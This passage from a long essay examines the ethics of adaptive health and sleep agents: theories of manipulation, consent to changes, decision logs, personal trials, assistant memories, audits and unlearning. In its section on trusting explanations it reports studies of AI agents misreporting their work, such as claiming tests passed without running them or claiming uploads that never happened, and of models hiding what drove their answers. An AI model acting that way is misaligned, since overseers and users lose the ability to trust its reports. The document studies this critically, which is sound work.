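Yeung's most useful point about consent is that people have a right not to be deceived, separate from their right to privacy. A customer who lets a company use her data has waived at most her right to privacy. Yeung imagines a social network that wants to sway an election. A notice that its feed serves the company's commercial success would not authorize this, but a notice that the feed encourages users to favor the company's preferred candidates might. Users who stayed after the second notice would be giving "second order consent", which means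 agreeing that the company may withhold certain things from them. Yeung doubts that this consent would count for much, since so few people read such notices.

The sleep company could ask for the same kind of consent: "We may adjust your lighting in the evening, and we won't tell you when." The customer would then know what kind of influence to expect, but not when.

Klenk argues that this approach looks for the wrong thing, because people can manipulate others openly. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. He hides nothing, yet he seems to have manipulated her. Klenk adds the case of an expert in online advertising who sees more and more ads for baby products as she turns 30. Although she knows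 exactly how the targeting works, the ads make her doubt her decision not to have children.

He also sees a problem with responsibility. If an influence stops being manipulation once its target sees through it, then whether a car salesman manipulates a buyer depends partly on how alert the buyer is. Governments might conclude that they should teach people to spot tricks instead of stopping the companies that use them.

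Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that what Janice's father does is wrong but isn't manipulation. They could also count attempts to hide an influence, even failed ones, which Klenk agrees would solve the problem of responsibility. Neither reply helps much with the guilt-inducing reminder, which appears in plain view on the customer's phone. Klenk's objection seems right to the extent that a rule against hidden influence could miss this reminder, though it would cover the lamp.

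He proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A person acts manipulatively if she tries to get someone to do something without caring whether her method reveals any reasons for doing it. A reminder that she sleeps less after late nights on her phone gives the customer a reason to go to bed, while "You've let yourself down again tonight" may get her there just as fast without giving her a reason.

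By this definition, an algorithm that keeps whichever messages earn the most reward is careless almost by design, because the reward doesn't measure whether users learned anything. Even Oralytics might count as careless, unless the people who wrote its messages made sure the messages gave reasons. But Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, so his definition is more useful for deciding which messages to review than which to ban.

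### Whose interests the system serves

Sax agrees that manipulators rarely announce what they are doing, but he argues that finding out doesn't necessarily protect a user. He imagines a former data scientist at the meditation app Headspace who knows all its techniques. If the app has correctly identified her insecurities, it may still get her to buy a subscription.

On his account, manipulation has four features. It is intentional. It serves the manipulator's ends and either disregards the other person's interests or attends to them only because that is useful. It targets characteristics that the manipulator can exploit. And the manipulator doesn't draw attention to it.

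Sax worries about health apps in particular because of how they make money. Whether an app sells ads, subscriptions, extra features or data, more active users mean more income, so the company has a reason to maximize use and present that use as better health. As evidence, he cites a 2018 job ad in which Headspace sought an analyst to find "key levers for new user growth, retention, and revenue". He admits that the ad doesn't prove how the app works. Many subscription businesses would advertise the same job, so the ad is better evidence of the incentive than of what the company does.

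Sax argues that the definition does not make all commerce manipulative, even though every shop deliberately pursues its own profit, because all four features must be present. He concedes that someone could stretch the definition to cover a billboard, but a billboard shows everyone the same message and collects no information about them. A health app can gather information about a user over months and reach her when it is most effective. In *Between Empowerment and Manipulation*, a book from the same year, he argues for judging this continuing relationship instead of each interaction separately.

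A harder objection is that the two sets of interests often overlap. The sleep company may keep its subscribers by helping them sleep. Sax accepts that an app needs much the same data to help people as to manipulate them. If the agent learns that the customer lies awake worrying at 2 a.m., it could send her a calming message the next evening or try to sell her a course. To tell which kind of system she has, she would need to know what the company has told it to maximize, because neither the data nor any single message would settle the question.

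### Steering that could withstand publicity

The most permissive position comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the theory of nudging. Hansen and Jespersen summarize it in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*. On this view, people's surroundings always influence their choices, so objecting to influence as such makes little sense. A nudge is acceptable if it leaves people free to choose and passes the philosopher John Rawls's "publicity principle".

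In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein explain that this principle bars a government from adopting any policy it could not or would not justify publicly. One reason is practical, since a government that breaks the principle risks embarrassment if the truth comes out. The more important reason is respect, since a government that couldn't defend its policy in public would be treating citizens as tools.

Sunstein (2024) counts reminders as nudges and warns against judging all nudges together, because an objection to default rules may not apply to a reminder. This is sensible advice for the sleep agent. A company would not need to defend a ten-minute change in a reminder at length, and if it could explain the change without embarrassment, it would owe the customer nothing more.

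The principle is harder to apply to companies because Thaler and Sunstein wrote it for governments, which voters can remove. Customers can leave a company, but only if they notice what it is doing. The principle also requires only that a government be willing to defend a policy publicly, and the government can decide whether it is willing without publishing anything. A company that applies this test to itself in private may too easily decide that it passes.

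In *Nudge and Democracy*, Farrell (2011) describes an article he wrote with Cosma Shalizi, which objects to nudging because it lacks feedback, not because it is coercive. The objection applies even to a closed loop that collects feedback all day, because the sleep agent measures whether the customer's behavior changed as intended, not whether she wanted the agent to try to change it. Publicity is also a weak safeguard when only one person sees each message. Journalists and other customers can see a cafeteria's layout, but only she sees a guilt-inducing reminder at 10:10 p.m.

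Thaler and Sunstein's defenders could meet these objections by requiring the company to actually publish its goal, the data it uses and the kinds of message it sends, and to let people complain. That would make the principle much stronger, but the company would have to tell users a good deal about the system, which is close to what Susser wants.

### People who cannot tell when they need help

Just-in-time interventions are based on the premise that people often don't recognize when they are vulnerable. Some designers may conclude that asking them is pointless. The evidence for the premise is mixed, but if it is true of the customer, she can't tell at 11 p.m. that another hour on her phone will ruin her night, so her answer to "Do you need a reminder?" is unreliable.

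This is a good reason not to ask her at 11 p.m. She could still say on Sunday morning whether she wants reminders at such moments, and on Monday she could understand a note saying that the agent had sent one. To justify never telling her, the company would need to show that she can't understand her own habits even in hindsight, or that knowing would make the help ineffective. Research on disclosed nudges offers little support for the second claim. It may be legitimate to worry that people at risk of suicide might use the details to avoid help, but they could do so only if they understood their situation rather well.

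The premise is also irrelevant to most of the six changes. The agent revises its reminders once a day, so nobody has to rush a decision during a vulnerable moment. Whatever the customer's state at 11 p.m., the company can ask her the next day whether it may read her message metadata.

Asking her helps the agent learn whether she needs help, and it also respects her right to decide which goals to pursue and how a company may treat her along the way. She has that right even if she misjudges how tired she is. If the agent tells her that her worst nights follow late texting, she may also learn to recognize those moments herself.

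Children and people in crisis need different rules. Klenk notes that parents often steer young children without giving reasons, because the children can't yet grasp them, and he suspects that this is often permissible. Selling an app doesn't give a company the same latitude. A parent should approve the goal, the data and the kinds of influence, and the child should get an explanation she can understand. Parental consent is a weak basis for using guilt or for trying to increase app use or product sales, since the child would bear the harm and could hardly object.

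In an emergency, a system may have to call for help before anyone can ask the user for consent. Susser cites the philosopher Robert Goodin's principle that people whose choices can harm another person's interests have a special responsibility to protect those interests. This supports acting first under a plan the user agreed to earlier and explaining the action to her afterwards, but not testing new wording on her during the crisis.

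### Judging the six changes

None of these writers discusses the sleep agent, so the verdicts below apply their principles to it. "Ask" means the company needs new consent.

| Change | Consent to limits | Autonomous authorization | No hidden influence | Whose interests | Publicly defensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder moves by ten minutes | Covered | Covered | Fine if she knows the timing adapts | Fine | Fine |
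| Guilt-inducing wording | Covered | Ask | Explain the tactic | Depends on whom it is meant to benefit | Doubtful |
| Agent reads message metadata | Ask | Ask | Ask, to respect her privacy | Depends on the use | No clear answer |
| Lamp dims | Ask | Ask | Tell her, or get her consent to secrecy | Fine if it is for her sleep | Fine |
| Agent favors app use | Ask | Ask | Tell her | Probably manipulative, even if she finds out | Fails |
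| Agent promotes a paid course | Ask | Ask | Label it as an ad | Manipulative if it secretly targets a weakness | Passes only if open |

Consent to limits permits the guilt-inducing message only because the customer accepted changes in wording. If the company had added "but we will never use guilt or fear", the same view would forbid it. The company writes the terms, so it largely controls what this view permits.

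The metadata also reveals something about her friends, who haven't consented. In *Personalised context-aware digital health interventions*, Simons, Ligtenberg and colleagues note that researchers don't know what data people are willing to share in exchange for more personalised support. They suggest that processing data on the phone, without sending it to a server, could ease the problem. That would limit who sees the metadata, but the agent could still work out that she quarrels with someone most Thursdays and adjust its reminders accordingly.

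Susser describes a close precedent for the paid course, an app from the fitness-tracker maker Garmin that detected when a user had walked less than usual. It showed her a graph of the decline beside "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep program. Clearly labeling the advertisement would have removed the disguise, but Sax would also want to know whether the company had picked that moment because she was likely to feel bad about herself.

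The positions start from different principles, but together they point to five grounds for asking again:

- The system takes on a new goal, as when the agent starts to favor app use.
- It uses a new kind of data, such as message metadata.
- It influences the user in a new way. A reminder asks her to do something, while a dimming lamp acts on her body and a guilt-inducing message acts on her opinion of herself.
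- The risk rises. Ten minutes matter little for a bedtime reminder but may matter for medication, and a message that merely annoys one user could hurt another who is depressed.
- Someone else stands to benefit, such as a partner company, an employer or an insurer.

No single position supports all five equally. The publicity principle offers little guidance on data, for example, and under consent to limits, a new kind of influence requires new consent only if the original terms were specific. But a change that meets none of the five, such as the ten-minute move, needs no new consent under any of these positions.

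Small changes can add up. If the agent moved the reminder ten minutes later every night, it would arrive at 1:30 a.m. after three weeks, although no single change was worth asking the customer about. Sax's advice to judge the whole relationship helps here, as does an outer limit, such as "between 9 and 11 p.m.", that the customer can approve once.

The positions differ most clearly on the lamp. Dimming it helps her do what she wants to do, and the company could defend it in public. She has no complaint if the wrong lies in working against people's interests, but she does if it lies in taking part of a decision away from her, even if she sleeps well. Susser leaves open whether hidden influence that benefits a person is always wrong. For a company, the disagreement matters little in practice unless telling her would spoil the effect, and a lamp probably works just as well on someone who knows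 about it.

People also disagree about whether consent can make the guilt-inducing message acceptable. Some people like a harsh coach and would choose that wording if the app offered it. The message would then be a service they had requested, though the company should make it easy to switch off on a bad night. The objection is to an agent that discovers by experiment that guilt works on a particular woman and uses it without asking her.

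Consent does the least to justify changing the system's goal toward app use. Yeung observes that liberal political theory offers few objections to such a technique once the company has properly disclosed it and the user has agreed. But the customer came for help with her sleep, and keeping her in the app competes with that goal. If she must accept the new goal to keep her reminders, her agreement is little evidence that she wants it. The company could find out by letting her refuse the new goal and keep her reminders as they were.

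## How could a user check what the system has done?

The sleep company's customer can object to a guilt-inducing message because she has read it, but to object to a new goal or ask why no reminder came on Tuesday, she needs a way to find out what the agent did. Few systems make this easy. Fiedler and colleagues found that hardly any even explain why a prompt has appeared.

### What a decision log should contain

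Oralytics kept a decision log so that researchers could check its algorithm after the trial, and the sleep company could keep a similar one for its customer to read. Suppose the company also makes its agent easier to check by letting a random draw decide, each afternoon, whether the customer gets her walking reminder. An invented log entry for one afternoon might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
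|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 3:00 p.m. |
| Data seen | 2,140 steps so far today; 6 hours 10 minutes of sleep last night; television data missing |
| Options available | Send the walking reminder, or send nothing |
| Option chosen | Send nothing (probability of sending: 0.5) |
| Rule version | 12, which added the walking reminder on Sunday |
| Goal | Sleep at least seven hours |
| Reason | The random draw withheld the reminder. The rule exists because she has slept less after days with fewer steps. |

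A user of a sleep app could check what it has done by reading a log of its decisions. The log would include afternoons when the app sent no reminder, which she could not reconstruct from the notifications on her phone. Each entry would also give the version number of the rule the app followed, so she could find the day the rule changed. If the company changed the app's goal to getting her to open it more, the entry's goal field would show the change, even if every reminder still read like advice about sleep.

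This example is based on the home sleep system that Rezaee and Boccagno built, which keeps a similar log. After each run, the agent records the time, the dates and amount of data it reviewed, any missing data, the patterns it found, its decision on each reminder and its reasoning. The log can also include changes to the household software's settings and any errors.

Seven of the eight test runs changed nothing, but each left a record, so the user could tell whether the agent had decided to make no change or the run had crashed. Oralytics participants whose phones received blank schedules had no such record and could not have known whether the algorithm or a fault had stopped their prompts.

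Rezaee and Boccagno's list of fields does not include the options the agent considered and rejected, the language model's version, or the probability of sending a reminder. The agent had no known probability to record because it didn't withhold reminders at random. A user can request some of the missing fields by editing the agent's plain-text instruction file, which also determines what the agent records.

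Few systems let users read their rules this easily, let alone rewrite them. But the file contains only the agent's instructions. To see what the agent did, a user has to check the log and the household software's settings. A user who edits the file will still need the old copy to check decisions the agent made under it.

### Can the user trust the explanation?

The simplest check is to read the reason in the log. If the system decides with a formula like the one in Oralytics, software could generate an exact reason from the inputs, the probability and the random draw. A language model writes its reason as text, which may not match what led to the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches.

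*Lie to Me* (2026) gave 12 reasoning models questions with hints and examined the 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. On average, the models acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning 69.7% of the time, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9%. The average was 82.6% under a second scoring method, so the result depends partly on what counts as an acknowledgment. For a sleep agent, the hint might be a line in its instructions about a partner's commission. The agent could recommend the partner's course and give the customer's insomnia as its only reason.

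Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more to like in such explanations. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. In one of their tasks, a model judges from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a patient who differs in at most two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

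score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanation of its own answer also improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

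However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

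Small models misled most often. Among the proprietary models, larger ones did not score consistently better, so there is little reason to assume the problem disappears as models improve.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs. A customer who asks the agent twice why it added the walk may therefore get two different reasons, and neither is necessarily the actual cause.

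She can still check parts of an explanation. If the logged reason for the reminder is a link between steps and sleep, she can check whether that link exists in her own data. If she runs the system at home, she could also test whether the link affected the recommendation by removing the step counter from the instructions and running the agent again on the same month of data. If it still recommended a walk, the steps were probably not the main reason. She would need to run both versions several times, since the results might vary by chance. A subscriber to a commercial service could not do this test unless the company gave her a way to rerun the agent.

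An agent may also misreport what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' reports with records of their sessions. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files without running them. Another claimed to have uploaded changes when it hadn't. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behavior. That figure is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions.

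These findings are a reason to keep a log that the agent doesn't write. The home system already has most of the parts for this, because the household software stores the reminder rules in a file and records events in its own database. If the agent logged "no change" on a day when the rule file changed, the user could find the mismatch by comparing the log with the file.

### Comparing days with and without the reminder

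Even an honest explanation wouldn't show whether the reminder works. To check this, the customer could compare her nights after a reminder with her nights without one, much as researchers do in a micro-randomized trial. The comparison is fair because a random draw decides when she gets a reminder, but she could detect only large effects from one person's data.

Suppose that over 140 days she gets the reminder on 70 days and not on the other 70, and that she reaches her goal of seven hours on about half of all nights. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is:

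√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 70 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 70) ≈ 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points

A difference is usually distinguished from chance when it is at least twice the standard error, or about 17 points here. If she reached her goal on 55% of nights with the reminder and 45% without it, the 10-point gap could easily be luck. The test will also miss many real effects. If the reminder raised her success rate by 17 points, the observed difference would reach the threshold only about half the time.

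To detect a difference of 5 points, she would need about 770 days of each kind, or more than four years of data. By then her job, her health and the agent's rules would probably have changed.

Measuring her sleep in minutes uses more of the information. If her sleep varies from night to night with a standard deviation of an hour, 70 nights of each kind give a standard error of about 10 minutes, so a difference of more than 20 minutes would be detectable. The largest effect in the Japanese sleep trial described earlier, about 40 minutes, would be visible in one person's data, but a gain of 10 minutes probably would not.

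The comparison is misleading if the system sends reminders more often on some kinds of day than on others, as a learning system does. In another invented example, the customer has 70 stressful days and 70 calm days. The agent sends the reminder with probability 0.8 on stressful days and 0.2 on calm ones. She sleeps well after 30% of the stressful days and 70% of the calm days, and the reminder makes no difference.

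| | Stressful days | Calm days | Nights of good sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reminder | 56 | 14 | 38% |
| Without reminder | 14 | 56 | 62% |

The reminder has no effect, but it appears to lower her chance of a good night by 24 points, well above the threshold. The difference disappears if she compares only days on which the agent had the same probability of sending it. She can make that comparison only if the log records the probability for every decision, including the decisions to send nothing.

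The more comparisons she makes, the more false alarms she will get. If she checks 20 things that the reminder doesn't affect, such as her mood, her weight and her sleep on each day of the week, about one will stand out by chance. An app that did the calculation for her could help by choosing one main outcome in advance and showing the range of uncertainty around the result.

### Did the system personalize at all?

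A user can't confirm a company's claim that its app learns what works for each user just by looking at a chart of the algorithm's estimates. The estimates can settle into a clear pattern even when there was nothing to learn, because the algorithm chooses interventions partly at random and learns from noisy data. Each new estimate builds on the last, so a few lucky days early on can influence the estimates for weeks.

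*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this and applies it to HeartSteps, an app that encouraged people with mildly high blood pressure to be more active. Five times a day, its algorithm decided whether to suggest activity, then counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. The algorithm learned separately for each of 91 users, whereas Oralytics pooled its users' data.

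For one user, the algorithm's estimates favored sending suggestions almost from the start and never wavered. To find out whether chance could produce such a pattern, Ghosh and colleagues used resampling, which here means rerunning the algorithm many times on simulated data:

1. They fitted a model of each user's steps to that user's real data.
2. They set the benefit of a suggestion to zero in the model, but kept the circumstances the user had really been in and the unexplained ups and downs in their steps.
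3. They ran the learning algorithm from the beginning on this simulated user 500 times, with new random draws each time.
4. They counted how often the result looked at least as personalized as the real one.

A user counted as apparently personalized if the estimates favored sending suggestions on at least 90% of days or on at most 10%. Of the 63 users with enough reliable data, 18 met this standard. But suggestions had no effect in the simulated trials, and about 20% of those trials still produced at least 18 such users, so the result was no evidence of learning.

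The direction of the estimates was more informative. The algorithm favored sending suggestions for 17 of the 18 users, more than in any of the 500 simulated trials. It had apparently learned that suggestions helped a good number of people. When Ghosh and colleagues tested the 18 users individually, the pattern held up for 13, including the user whose estimates never wavered, but it could have been chance for the other five.

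They also tested whether the algorithm had learned to treat a person differently in different circumstances. It had apparently learned to do so based on the person's location and how much their steps at that time of day had varied over the past week. The apparent pattern for app use, which the designers had expected to matter, was probably noise. The Oralytics team later ran a test, described above, that follows the same logic.

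The test depends on a simplified model of how people's step counts respond to the intervention, and it could not assess 28 of the 91 users because their data were too sparse. It also shows only whether the algorithm's randomness could explain a pattern, not whether following the pattern was good for the user, so an app that had learned to alarm anxious people would pass.

A user could not run this test from her log alone, because it also requires the algorithm's code and starting estimates, but the company could run it and give her the result. The sleep agent has no formula to simulate, so the company could instead shuffle a customer's month of data, pairing each day's steps with a different night's sleep to break any real link between them. If the agent still reported a link and added a walking reminder in a third of several hundred shuffles, the customer would have little reason to trust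 the original reminder.

### Profiles and memories that users can read

The information a system holds about a user can affect many decisions. If a sleep agent records "has insomnia" after one bad week, it may choose different reminders for months. General-purpose assistants now keep such profiles, usually called memories, and researchers have begun to examine them.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request, although the researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and may have missed indirect ones. About 28% of the memories contained personal data, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions.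 Most memories (84%) were directly grounded in what the person had said.

A memory can be based on a conversation and still distort it. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied donated ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that over 95% of memory entries were created automatically. They report that the process tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. The user is best placed to correct such an error, if she can find it.

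*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested whether users can find out what an assistant has remembered about them. The researchers invented people with 83 personal details, such as an age, a home address or an illness, and mentioned these details to five assistants in ordinary conversations. They then looked at the memory page, asked a general question about what the assistant remembered, and asked about each detail separately. The details had unusual values, so an assistant was unlikely to guess them, and the researchers had switched off access to past chats. The table gives the share of the 83 details that each method revealed.

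| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

On average, the memory pages showed 21% of the details, while asking about each detail specifically revealed 42%. But a user would have to know what to ask about, which is hard if the problem is a memory she doesn't expect the system to have.

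OpenAI has also been moving ChatGPT away from a list of memories that users can read one by one. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced a system that continually rewrites the assistant's memory in the background and shows users a summary they can correct. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may leave out details. ChatGPT may also list sources under an answer, such as a past chat or an email that helped personalize it. This list is closer to a decision log than the summary is, because it connects stored information to a particular answer, but the help page says it may not include every factor.

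Users differ in how much of this checking they want to do. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions. One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while another wanted an editable memory store where they could mark entries as outdated or wrong. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that users should be able to inspect and edit an agent's memory, and that regulators should stop developers from hiding these controls deep in a settings menu.

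Even with better controls, users still have to look for mistakes one by one. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, tested standing rules instead. They asked 146 people what they had told an assistant and later wanted it to forget, and sorted the answers into 15 categories. Users of their system, FENCE, select categories in advance, and it keeps any conversation in those categories out of the assistant's memory. The 15 people who tried it found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards, and said they understood more clearly what the assistant would remember. All of them had previously wanted an assistant to forget something, so they may care more about this than most users.

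A standing rule gives the user less to check, but she still has to trust that the system follows it. Even a complete, accurate profile would show her what information the system has about her but not what the system uses it for.

### What only outsiders can see

A user can't tell from their own records whether other people get different messages. In the earlier hypothetical example, an app learned to send alarming messages to the one user in ten who worried about their health. Even with a complete log of their own messages, no user would have seen that pattern.

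Someone with every user's logs could detect the effect. With 1,000 users and 70 decisions of each kind per user, the standard error of the average effect falls from 8.5 percentage points for one user to about 0.27, if the decisions are independent. A difference of little more than half a point would then be detectable. For the 100 worried users alone, the threshold would be about 1.7 points. An analyst would still have to think of examining them separately, because the average over all users could look good.

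Outsiders without access to the logs can create test accounts, as Jarin and colleagues did. They could make two accounts that differ in one respect, such as whether the user opens the app at 2 a.m., and compare the messages each receives. Auditors need to make some of the accounts look like those of vulnerable users, because random accounts could miss the people a system targets. If a system targets one user in fifty, as the models trained on simulated feedback did, a set of 50 random accounts has a 36% chance of including nobody it would target.

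Auditors can also use test accounts to check a company's controls. After Jarin and colleagues deleted everything they could, all five assistants still revealed some details, though Gemini and Claude revealed far fewer than ChatGPT and Replika. However, test accounts can show what a sleep app sends but not how it affects people, because the users are invented. Auditors would also have to fake convincing data from a wearable device.

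Donated data come from real people and show how a system behaved over months. Dash and colleagues used the right of access, and Zaman and Hoque used ChatGPT's export feature. But volunteers may differ from other users, and they can donate only what the company gives them. Neither data set included the reward used in training or the answers the system rejected. Both studies also examined the older list of saved memories, so their results may not apply to the system that OpenAI introduced in June.

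University researchers have done most of this work so far, and consumer organizations could run similar tests. A full check, including the resampling test, requires the decision logs and the algorithm itself. A regulator with the power to demand them could do it, and so could an auditor the company hires, although a hired auditor depends on the company for its next contract. If the logs are anonymous, an auditor who discovers that alarming messages go mainly to people awake at 2 a.m. can report the pattern but can't warn those people, because only the company knows who they are.

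## Can an adjustment be reversed?

Suppose the sleep company's customer finds in her log that the agent added a walking reminder three weeks ago, and she asks the company to undo it. The company can quickly delete the reminder, but that doesn't undo its effects on her. She has walked most afternoons since then, and she may now believe that her step count determines how she sleeps. The agent also has three more weeks of data that its reminder influenced, and some changes to the system are hard to reverse too.

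### Deleting reminders, rules and memories

In the home sleep system, the user can delete a reminder to walk from the rule file, but the agent may write it again. The link between steps and sleep is still in the data, and the agent's check for similar reminders will no longer find one. To make the deletion last, the user also has to add an instruction such as "don't suggest walks".

Restoring an earlier rule file undoes several changes at once, including any the user liked. To restore it, she would stop the agent, copy back the old rule file and the instruction file from the same date, and restart the agent. She needs both because the instruction file contains the goal and the list of permitted data. If someone had changed the goal to getting her to open the app more often and she restored only the rules, the agent could start rewriting the rules to serve that goal the next day.

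Stored memories are harder to clear because a system may keep both a conversation and a summary of it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which researchers planted invented details in 50 conversation histories, deleted them and then tried to extract them. When the researchers deleted only the original text, they could still recover about a fifth of the planted material from the leakier of two memory stores. Rewriting the summaries cut this to about a tenth, and after both stores were purged, the tests found nothing. The audit did not check whether later conversations could bring the details back.

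Xu and colleagues also distinguish between deleting a record, suppressing an answer, and removing the record's influence. An agent told never to mention a customer's insomnia might still choose reminders suited to an insomniac. Deletion also does not undo what an agent has already done elsewhere, such as texting the customer's partner to ask for quiet after ten.

### Why a pooled model is hard to reset

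Because Trella and colleagues pooled everyone's data in a single model, Oralytics had no separate rule for each person that anyone could restore.

Part of removing one participant would be easy. The algorithm calculates its estimates from sums over all the recorded decisions, so the team could subtract her 140 decisions and get the estimates that the other participants' records support. But those records would have been different without her:

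1. One week, her brushing raises the estimated benefit of evening prompts.
2. On Sunday, the algorithm raises the probability of an evening prompt for everyone in a similar context, say from 0.41 to 0.57.
3. Over the next week, other people get more prompts, and some of them brush differently.
4. The following Sunday, the algorithm learns from their brushing.

Subtracting her records takes her brushing out of the model, but it doesn't undo the changes her data led to in other people's brushing. Nobody knows how those people would have brushed with fewer prompts. Even a simple recalculation needs complete records, and an engineering fault made the data of 7 of the 79 participants unusable.

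A participant's influence on the algorithm would depend on when she joined. The algorithm relied on its starting estimates until the first Sunday after the 15th participant began. At the planned rate of five new people every two weeks, the first participant would have supplied more than a tenth of the data behind the first rule the algorithm learned, but by the end of the study she would have been one of 79 participants.

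Other people's data shaped her prompts in the same way. Resetting to the starting estimates would not remove that influence, because Trella and colleagues based those estimates partly on the pilot study.

If each participant had a separate model, the team could restore one person's model to its starting point. In the simulations after the trial, using separate models instead of pooling would have lowered the average brushing score by only about a third of a second. That seems a small loss for being able to reset a participant's model, although the team's simulations before the trial had favored pooling in every version they tried. Designers could also combine a shared model with a personal correction for each user. A user could then reset her correction, but her past influence on the shared model would remain.

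### What machine unlearning can do

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model without necessarily retraining it from scratch. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, give a strict definition for algorithms that learn from one user after another:

U(A(z₁, …, z_T), z_t, z′) has the same distribution as A(z₁, …, z_{t−1}, z′, z_{t+1}, …, z_T)

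Here A is the learning algorithm, z₁ to z_T are the users, and U is the unlearning procedure, which replaces the deleted user z_t with a dummy user z′. The dummy might, for example, represent a neutral interaction. After the deletion, every possible result must be exactly as likely as if the dummy had been in z_t's place from the start.

To reduce the computation this takes, the algorithm adds random noise to its running totals as it learns, so that no single user can change the result much. A number called ρ limits that change. If ρ is small, the existing result would usually have been just as plausible with the dummy, and the system can keep it. Otherwise it has to relearn. The expected computation for a deletion is about ρ√(ln T) times that of full retraining, where T is the number of users. With ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 users, that is 30%. Halving ρ halves the computation, but the extra noise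 makes the algorithm learn more slowly, so users get worse choices in the meantime.

The method as it stands would not fit Oralytics. It assumes a limited list of possible situations and users who come one at a time, whereas Oralytics used continuous averages and its participants overlapped. The mathematics also represents each user as a table of responses to every possible sequence of actions, but a real log contains only a user's responses to the prompts she received.

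Oralytics belongs to a simpler family of algorithms called bandits. *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes its work on deleting individual records from bandits as a first step. It covers only algorithms that learn from a fixed data set, whereas Oralytics makes choices that affect the data it collects next.

More methods exist for language models, but they are not mature. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness. A determined questioner may still be able to extract an answer that the model has stopped giving. Xu and colleagues add that tests of a model alone can't show that a whole system has forgotten something, because the system's memory or a later update may bring the information back. OpenAI avoided these problems when it withdrew the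 GPT-4o update, because it still had the previous model and could restore it.

Even perfect unlearning would mainly help a customer who wants to leave and have her data removed. If she wants to stay but dislikes her reminders, removing her data from a large pooled model would barely change them, because other people's data largely determine which reminders she gets.

### What should a user return to?

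The simplest state to restore is no intervention. Any app can offer this, but it removes too much for someone who wants to keep her bedtime reminder and objects only to last week's new wording.

Original settings are a designer's first guess, not a neutral baseline. Results from the Oralytics trial contradicted the algorithm's starting estimates in at least one context, so returning a participant to those estimates would have discarded what the algorithm had learned since.

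Restoring the last version the user approved fits the idea of consent best, because she accepted those terms. It should be the default if the company saved that version and she approved something more specific than the terms at sign-up. An approved version can still become outdated. If she has since moved to a night shift, her old bedtime reminder may come while she is at work, so the company should show her what the old rules would do this week before it restores them. She should also have the separate choice of stopping everything. Medication reminders need more care because a missed dose can hurt someone, and her doctor may need to help decide what replaces them.

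### What a correction can undo in a person

Experiments that deceive people offer some of the best evidence on whether an intervention's effects on a person can be undone. Researchers usually end these experiments by debriefing participants, telling them what was false and why. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*. Misinformation about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with unrelated content. Among people who received a standard debrief before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher. Standard debriefs worked better for harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

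A better debrief gave participants a detailed fact-check and required them to tick a box confirming that they had seen false information. It improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debrief made no detectable difference. Some participants may have answered to be consistent with the box they had just ticked, and Clayton and colleagues did not test whether the improvement lasted.

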